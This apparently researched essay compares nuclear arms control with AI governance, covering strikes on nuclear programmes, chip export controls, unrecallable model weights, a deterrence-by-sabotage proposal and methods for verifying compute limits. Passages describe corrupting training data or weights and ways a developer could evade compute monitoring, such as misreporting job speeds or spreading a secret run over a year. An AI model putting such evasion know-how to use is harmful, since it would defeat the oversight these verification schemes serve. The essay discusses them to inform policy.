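The attack destroyed the Osirak reactor but may have strengthened Iraq's nuclear programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision, and that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much better-funded effort to enrich uranium. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, estimates that the programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000. Osirak was also poorly suited to making plutonium secretly, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have visited it.

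Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb, which captured Iraqi recordings and documents support. They add that Iraq had to start again with slow and difficult methods of enrichment and still had no bomb ten years later. The two sides' claims are partly compatible, because the attack probably closed one route to a bomb and made Saddam try harder on another, which inspectors did not find until after the Gulf War. Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb overall depends on how soon Iraq could have got plutonium out of Osirak unnoticed, and nobody can test that.

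Syria did not respond in the same way. Israel destroyed a secret reactor there in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria had less money and fewer engineers than Iraq, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists, and American bombers then struck the buried enrichment plant at Fordow as well as Natanz and Isfahan. American officials variously estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months to about two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran. Force destroyed plants that had kept running despite sanctions and negotiations, but the IAEA has since been unable to say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. Iran's leaders also have a stronger motive to build a bomb than before, as Saddam did after 1981.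 Iran is not known to have built one, and it is too early to judge whether the attacks made one less likely.

### The treaty review of 2026

The attacks also divided the NPT's members, who meet every five years to review the treaty and judge each meeting largely by whether they can agree on a final document. The latest review ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three reviews in a row had failed. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had done so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying.

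Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle this time was a sentence in the final draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to the members.

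Iran was one problem, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators dropped a call for a successor to New START and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

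The American delegate said the review conferences might no longer be relevant after this meeting. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty itself remains in force. It has survived failed reviews since 1980. But she warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other states would keep their side of the bargain forever. The next review is in 2031.

### Export controls on AI chips

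The United States has tried to limit China's access to advanced AI much as the nuclear suppliers limited access to reprocessing plants. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls can work because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced lithography machines.

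The US government has not applied the controls consistently. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just within the limits, and officials then changed the limits. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a share of the revenue. The administration tightened access again in November 2026.

China's largest data centres still have much less computing power than America's. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same energy. The comparison covers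 only two sites, and a developer can spread its work across several, but it is still good evidence that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs.

Smuggling reduces the gap. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A few stolen kilograms of plutonium could make a bomb, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so customs officers have more chances to notice the smuggling.

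The nuclear history gives two reasons to expect the controls to weaken. China does not depend on the United States for its defence, so Washington cannot threaten it as it threatened South Korea. China also gets nothing in return for the controls, whereas NPT members receive help with nuclear power. A country in that position has a strong reason to build its own supply, as Pakistan did. According to TechNode, the Chinese company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models. The controls have probably delayed China, but they have not led it to stop.

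### Why nobody can recall a published model

On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department order made Anthropic suspend two models, which the company restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order worked quickly because customers never had copies of the models. They sent requests to computers run by Anthropic or its partners, and those companies could cut off access.

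The order would have been useless if Anthropic had already published the weights. A government can take back a nuclear weapon, however, because it is an object containing scarce material. South African workers melted down the uranium from their country's bombs. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from old warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. A state that changes its mind after disarming has to make new fissile material, which other governments may notice.

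Copying a file of model weights uses up nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later, and people kept sharing them despite Meta's takedown requests. Inspectors could compare South Africa's uranium with its production records, but no record shows how many people have copied a file. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

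Even willing users find it hard to give up a published model. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned in November 2026 that many American companies had built products on Chinese models with downloadable weights, and that removing those models later would take years.

Chip controls still limit how many people a published model can serve, but they help much less against a small group that wants one dangerous answer. A government that wants to keep a model from spreading therefore has to act before the developer releases it or a thief copies it. Ukraine, by contrast, could still return its warheads to Russia five years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

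### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

If controls on chips and models fail, governments may consider force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of force could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

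Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that is close to building AI far more capable than its rivals' systems. If it loses control of that AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. Its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could do so fairly easily. Spies could recruit insiders, hackers could corrupt the training data or the weights, and saboteurs could attack the cooling or power supply. As a last resort, a state could fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or spies. A government that understands this should therefore not start the race.

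Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this deterrence already exists without a treaty, but that governments would have to maintain it. They want rivals to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build large data centres far from cities, and to let each other inspect them so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

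The record of attacks on nuclear programmes gives reason to doubt this. Iraq, Syria and Iran, whose programmes were attacked, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre today could start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat to launch one may not be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks would probably be enough.

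A secret cyberattack on an AI training run is a weak deterrent. Part of the case for such an attack is that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help to hide the sabotage. But a developer that blames a software fault will try again. If the attacker reveals what it did, the developer learns which weakness to repair.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, which is a single event, but AI improves gradually, and an important advance may be a better training method that satellites cannot detect. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that the point at which AI takes over its own research would be too late and too vague to serve as the trigger. A government unsure how advanced its rival's AI was might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

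A successful attack might not stop the project for long, either. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, damaged about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them and later installed many more. An AI company that lost a data centre would still have its researchers, its code and probably a copy of its weights. It might divide its work among smaller, better-hidden sites, as Iraq hid its enrichment programme after Osirak, making the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues want harder to carry out.

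## Monitoring AI development with methods from nuclear verification

Rival governments would have less reason to sabotage each other's AI projects if they could agree on limits and check that both sides were keeping them. No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might verify one. Most of their proposals limit compute, because the chips that supply it are the part of AI development most like fissile material.

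*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The limit is low enough to ban a repeat of the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

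The time a run takes depends on the number and speed of the chips:

Time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 1,000 chips take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, take about five years.

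### Finding the chips

Inspectors would begin with an inventory of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. They could start at once if governments let them in.

Alternatively, they could locate chips remotely. Servers at known places would send each chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place, so chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

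Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to find, and a developer can divide a training run among several sites, but only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could register new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. The draft treaty would have intelligence agencies and police look for them using supply records, compulsory reports, electricity use and inspections of suspicious sites. Smuggling has already left gaps in the records, with an estimated 140,000 chips taken to China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours.

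Governments would then register the data centres that hold the chips. Scher and Thiergart would exempt sites that cannot support a large training run, but they warn that a cheating state might link several smaller sites, for example with 5,000 chips each. One such site would be enough to reach the draft treaty's limit, because 5,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in six days. The draft treaty would therefore move existing chips into monitored facilities.

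Outsiders can see the largest data centres without anyone's permission, because satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines during construction. Epoch AI (2026) reports that these sites are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes. But a site's electricity supply shows only how much computing it could do. The same chips might be training a new model, answering customers' questions with an old one, or forecasting the weather. Smaller sites are hard to notice. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only one or two megawatts, and two servers use less power than a fast charger for electric cars.

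### Accounting for what the chips compute

Inspectors need records from inside to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that the owner has described the declared work accurately and checking that there is no undeclared work.

For declared work, the owner would log each job, including the model, data and code, the chips it used and how long it took. A verifier could pick a few steps of a training run and repeat them from a saved copy of the weights to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that a cheat might design code or data to pass such a test, and that researchers still need to develop ways to detect this.

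Inspectors would look for undeclared work by subtracting the chip-hours that verified jobs used from the total available and checking whether enough remained for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2 per cent of them to rule out one secret run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent.

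Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant have the same difficulty, because a small percentage error can hide enough plutonium for several bombs. Closing the accounts monthly would help detect a secret training run completed within a month, because it would use almost a tenth of the 10,000 chips' time that month. But a developer willing to wait could make the run harder to detect by spreading it over the year.

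The subtraction also depends on how fast the declared jobs ran. If an owner logs a job as running at three-quarters of its real speed, the owner can use a quarter of the logged time for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want better methods for estimating the highest speed a job could reach and how much power it should draw.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips, which would reveal much less. During training, chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but give the group only a slow link to the outside. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per update, sending one full set of updates at ten megabytes a second would take more than two days, but the link would still be fast enough for text.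 Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not access to the code.

However, this method suits a higher limit than the draft treaty's, because 128 chips could complete a 10²⁴ run by themselves in about seven and a half months. It would also do less to slow reinforcement learning, because much of that work is generating text. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and the software rewards its successes.

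### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so one layer might catch a cheat who got past another.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but they need stronger security, and owners may have to replace older chips |
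| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show roughly how much computing took place, for comparison with the declared jobs | Needs sensors, trusted data centres and better tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
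| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The first three layers could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart were fairly hopeful about one device, a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It would save samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip could contact, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

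Physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready yet. If the United States and China suddenly wanted an agreement, they could send inspectors and cameras into the data centres they knew about and rely on informants and intelligence agencies to find the others. Both countries would have to tolerate far more foreign access than a finished device would require.

The draft treaty also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors cannot find a new training method in someone's notes by counting chips, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce these restrictions. This should work best against large projects, where many people know enough to expose a violation, and less well against a pair of servers that two people could run.

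### Why a compute limit goes out of date

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades because the amount needed for a chain reaction depends on the physics of plutonium, and even skilled designers can reduce it only so far. A compute limit restricts what an AI model can do only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

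If training methods became ten times more efficient, developers could use 10²³ operations to get the results that once took 10²⁴. The 16 chips would then need six months instead of five years. To keep the treaty equally strict, its members would have to lower the ban to 10²³ operations and the monitoring threshold to 10²¹. A single chip can reach 10²¹ in 29 days, so inspectors would have to track individual chips.

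Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model design and training methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take less than four years.

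Those experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations and tested the models mostly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs and more in large ones. Gains at the treaty's limit may therefore be greater than Patel and Han measured. But someone cheating with 16 chips might not benefit fully from methods that leading companies developed for much larger runs.

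Newer data from OpenAI suggest that progress has accelerated. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, measures how well its models predict text they have not seen. A model with a perplexity of five is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

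In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by 2 per cent a year and is now falling by 14 per cent.

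Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so training methods are not necessarily improving seven times faster. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, progress may soon slow again, but the episode would still be a warning to treaty negotiators that a company could put two years of improvements into its models within months, faster than governments usually revise a treaty.

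Scher and colleagues expect their limits to become less effective over time. They concede that models trained at the limit when the treaty takes effect could be "potentially much more" capable than models trained at that scale in 2025. Their treaty would let members change the thresholds, and it would restrict research to slow these gains in capability. Patel and Han's results suggest that the restrictions would have to cover the preparation of training data as well as algorithms. Data preparation would be hard to police because companies and universities collect and clean text for many other purposes.

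### Measuring the model instead

Pachocki wants AI companies to use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Such a limit would stay useful longer than a limit on compute, because it would apply to the result of pretraining regardless of the developer's methods.

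But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also notes Anthropic's worry that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

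In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into different units and are trained on different data. He still thinks the measure is useful, especially for following one company's progress.

Governments would also find a loss limit harder to verify than a compute limit. Inspectors can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they run, but to measure loss they have to run the model, and they need to know that the host has given them the right one. Some Nvidia chips can run code that both sides have approved while hiding the model and data from the verifier. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this protection would withstand a well-resourced government.

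Even if inspectors had the right model, they might not know what to look for. INF inspectors could tell banned missiles from permitted ones by physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable test that reveals harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

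### Can monitoring protect secrets?

Daley considers a milder agreement than the draft treaty. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring, but they could then go ahead. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A joint office would compare these with chip inventories and request a visit if it found a discrepancy. Governments might accept a lower threshold under this agreement than under a ban, because crossing it would not stop anyone's work.

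Daley still expects attempts to solve one verification problem to make another worse. More detailed records give more assurance but also reveal more, the dilemma Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. From a company's log of chip use, for example, a rival might learn when a new model was coming and how efficiently the company trained it. If the two governments make the records less detailed, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand closer inspection. Using AI to analyze the records would expose more violations but also more secrets.

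Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six layers, is more optimistic. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), he argues that suitable preparation could reduce the difficulties to ones that nuclear negotiators have already managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. States have also let the IAEA put cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

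Baker also finds that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though he acknowledges that the public would not know about a well-hidden violation. He quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information. But a government worried about spying might think of the UN inspections in Iraq, which the CIA reportedly used for its own purposes.

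Much depends on whether engineers can build the secure and affordable method Baker asks for, which would check chips without exposing what they compute. A device that reported only whether a data centre was complying would largely avoid Daley's dilemma. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might examine a model and report only its conclusions. Each government would first have to make sure that the device or AI system, which its rival might have partly built, contained no hidden functions. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with checks built into chips.

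Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can easily strengthen. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear plants, and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones. The original NPT safeguards were less adaptable. According to experts Baker cites, negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would report secret plants and that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry. Iraq proved them wrong, but the IAEA could get some of the powers it needed only through the Additional Protocol, which states can choose whether to join.

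Flexible powers would suit a compute limit, because governments would have to keep lowering it. They could also deter governments from joining, because a government might not know how much access it would eventually have to give. Baker notes that negotiators of the original safeguards had the opposite worry, that members would use any flexibility to weaken the system.

Panda and McKeon advise against designing verification around the worst case. On this view, an agreement could be worthwhile even if inspectors could not account for 99.2 per cent of a data centre's time, as long as they would probably notice a larger violation. Scher and colleagues have reason to be less tolerant, because they think a single project that produced superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Missile negotiators could accept some uncertainty because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance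 between two enormous arsenals. If one hidden training run could be decisive, inspectors would need to be much more reliable.

Panda and McKeon also call definitions "really annoying (and critical)". Negotiators of a compute limit would have to decide which chips counted as AI chips and whether to count fast, low-precision operations the same as slower, more precise ones. They would also have to decide whether to count reinforcement learning, or the compute an older model uses to write training text for a new one. If the treaty left out a stage, a developer could stay under the limit by moving work into it.

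Working out such details takes time, so Panda and McKeon want specialists to start before governments are ready to negotiate, and propose an exchange among verification experts. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is an encouraging precedent, since American and Soviet scientists learned facts about each other's test sites that they had argued over for a decade. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the proposed methods.

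Verification methods would not give a government a reason to want an agreement. Daley points out that some nuclear treaties depended partly on each superpower accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival even a warning. Baker does not address this objection, because his study covers verification and not the other reasons negotiations might fail. Scher and colleagues answer that a country that won the race would be destroyed by its own superintelligence, along with everyone else. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to act on this argument.

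## How much the historical cases prove about AI

Inspectors could check a compute limit only if governments agreed to one. People who expect governments to agree usually cite past cases in which governments restrained dangerous technologies. But writers may have picked those cases because they ended well, and AI may differ from earlier technologies in important ways. The best-known success, eight decades without nuclear war, may also owe much to luck.

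### Choosing the cases

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas gathered publicly documented technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built. Some of the delays were unplanned. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733, and English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases were deliberate. The United States dropped plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built.

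The list supports Maas's main point, that restraint is more common than people think, but it cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because it leaves out the failures. In 1899, for example, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several great powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and German airships were bombing London by 1915. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany, Britain and the United States abandoned that rule during the Second World War.

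Some of the cases are also weaker evidence than they look. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but historians have found that the shoguns controlled guns without abolishing them, and that many villagers kept them to protect crops. Maas thinks his list is probably too short, since a government that considers a weapon and then drops the idea may leave no record. That is fair, but secret violations also leave few records. For example, outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme mainly from managers who left the country.

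AI Impacts, a research group, chose its cases differently. Korzekwa explains that it looked for technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue, but that people avoided or approached cautiously. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied three:

- Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight could reduce global warming. The benefits might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a yearly cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research.
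- Many countries have banned nuclear power stations or made them much more expensive, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives. Safety oversight in the United States has made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month. Researchers ran the first such covid trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

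These cases counter the objection that people give up only technologies they don't want. But the group also selected cases in which people held back, so its cases can't show how often people do either.

Nuclear weapons are a better test because Bleek's data include the countries that went ahead, but the success rate still depends on which countries one counts.

| Countries counted | Number | Never acquired nuclear weapons | Share |
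|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members today | 193 | 183 | 95% |
| Countries that explored a weapons programme | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Countries that launched a programme | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Permanent members of the UN Security Council | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Maas says that states abandoned most of some 31 to 38 programmes, but he includes programmes that governments only considered, so his figure belongs with the second row. The lower rows are more relevant to AI, since the United States and China are well past exploring it. All five countries in the last row had tested a bomb by 1964, four years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, so the zero in that row doesn't measure how well the treaty has worked.

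### Restraint that cost something

Cases in which a government gave up a technology it never much wanted are weak evidence about AI. The governments that abandoned radiological weapons had atomic bombs to rely on, and so did Nixon when he gave up germ weapons. Teller's giant bomb would have been hard to deliver and would have destroyed little that smaller bombs could not.

Maas warns that when a government abandons a weapon because of its risks, people tend to assume afterwards that the weapon would never have worked. The government's actions before it stopped are better evidence of whether it wanted the weapon. South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant when the United States intervened, and the Soviet Union had already built and deployed the missiles it destroyed under the INF Treaty. Both governments gave up something they wanted and got something in return. South Korea kept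 American protection, and the United States destroyed hundreds of its own missiles too.

The costs in the AI Impacts cases are larger, but they did not fall on the people making the decisions. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Society might have gained trillions of dollars, while any one company or agency might have collected only about $10 billion. A power company that replaces coal earns nothing for the lung disease it prevents. Pfizer and Moderna would probably not have sold many more vaccines by finishing two months earlier.

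AI companies can keep much more of the value they create, as Korzekwa expected in 2023, when annual funding for AI was about $100 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, puts current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion and the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at under $50 billion.

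Maas also identifies features that seem to have helped governments abandon technologies on their own. Development was long and uncertain, with no profitable products along the way. A single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. By contrast, several AI companies compete, and they sell each model while they build the next. Public opinion is the most promising of these features for AI, since Korzekwa thought in 2023 that people were ready to support concrete limits on it.

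But opinion can change quickly, especially among scientists. Climate researchers treated reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth as almost taboo until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

To see how much the record since 1945 shows, suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of avoiding war for 81 years is then:

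(1 − p)⁸¹

If p, the yearly risk of nuclear war, is 3.6 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for this long is about 5 per cent. Any higher risk would make that chance smaller still, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below about 3.6 per cent. (A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 3.7 per cent.) This limit is not reassuring, because at 3.6 per cent a year the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another century would be only about one in forty.

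The true risk of nuclear war may be far lower than 1 per cent a year, but the absence of one since the Cuban missile crisis cannot establish that. Even if governments had run that serious a risk every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 64 years would have been 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 per cent.

The 81 years without nuclear war do provide some evidence that the yearly risk is low. The chance of going that long without a nuclear war is 44 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Someone who at first thought these two risks equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher one. But someone with a strong reason to believe in the higher risk could reasonably go on believing in it.

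These calculations treat every year alike, but most of the danger may have come in a few crises such as October 1962, when luck may have mattered a lot. Three crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war (the lower end of Kennedy's estimate for 1962), would leave only a 30 per cent chance of avoiding war. Future years may also differ from past ones. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are trying to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars.

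### The problem of being a survivor

The historical record makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone, for example, nobody would be here to count it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this problem the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each had an even chance of nuclear war in their first century with the bomb, and nine out of ten such wars killed everyone. On average, 500 planets would have no war, 450 would lose everyone, and 50 would have a war with survivors. Historians on the 550 surviving planets would find that only 9 per cent of their planets had had a war, although the real chance was 50 per cent. If every war killed everyone, all the surviving historians would find a peaceful record however high the risk had been, so that record would seem to provide no evidence about the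 risk.

One reply is that a nuclear war would probably have left many people alive, particularly in 1962, when few weapons had targets in the southern hemisphere. Historians in Argentina or New Zealand could have recorded it. If a war would have halved the number of people able to look back, and we reason as typical members of whatever population remains, the evidence for the lower risk in the earlier example weakens only from about 2.1:1 to about 1.6:1.

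A second reply applies even to a war that kills everyone. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, hears the shots and finds himself still alive. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, people who find themselves alive after 81 years have some reason to think the risk was low, because they were more likely to survive if it was low. Teruji Thomas reaches a similar conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). On this view, the historians in the example are wrong to ignore the dead planets. Each historian could have been on one of them, so the survival of their own planet is evidence that the risk was low.

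The second reply seems right if we can treat our own existence as something that might not have happened, which philosophers still dispute. But it only restores the evidence to its original strength, which was limited. Researchers can also study near misses, since people survive to record them. To estimate the probability of war from near misses, though, they would have to know how close each one came to war, and historians disagree about that even for the submarine B-59.

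AI has a much shorter record. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and by the same calculation, four years without a catastrophe imply only that the yearly risk is below 53 per cent. Even that limit assumes that today's models are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

### Private developers and public promises

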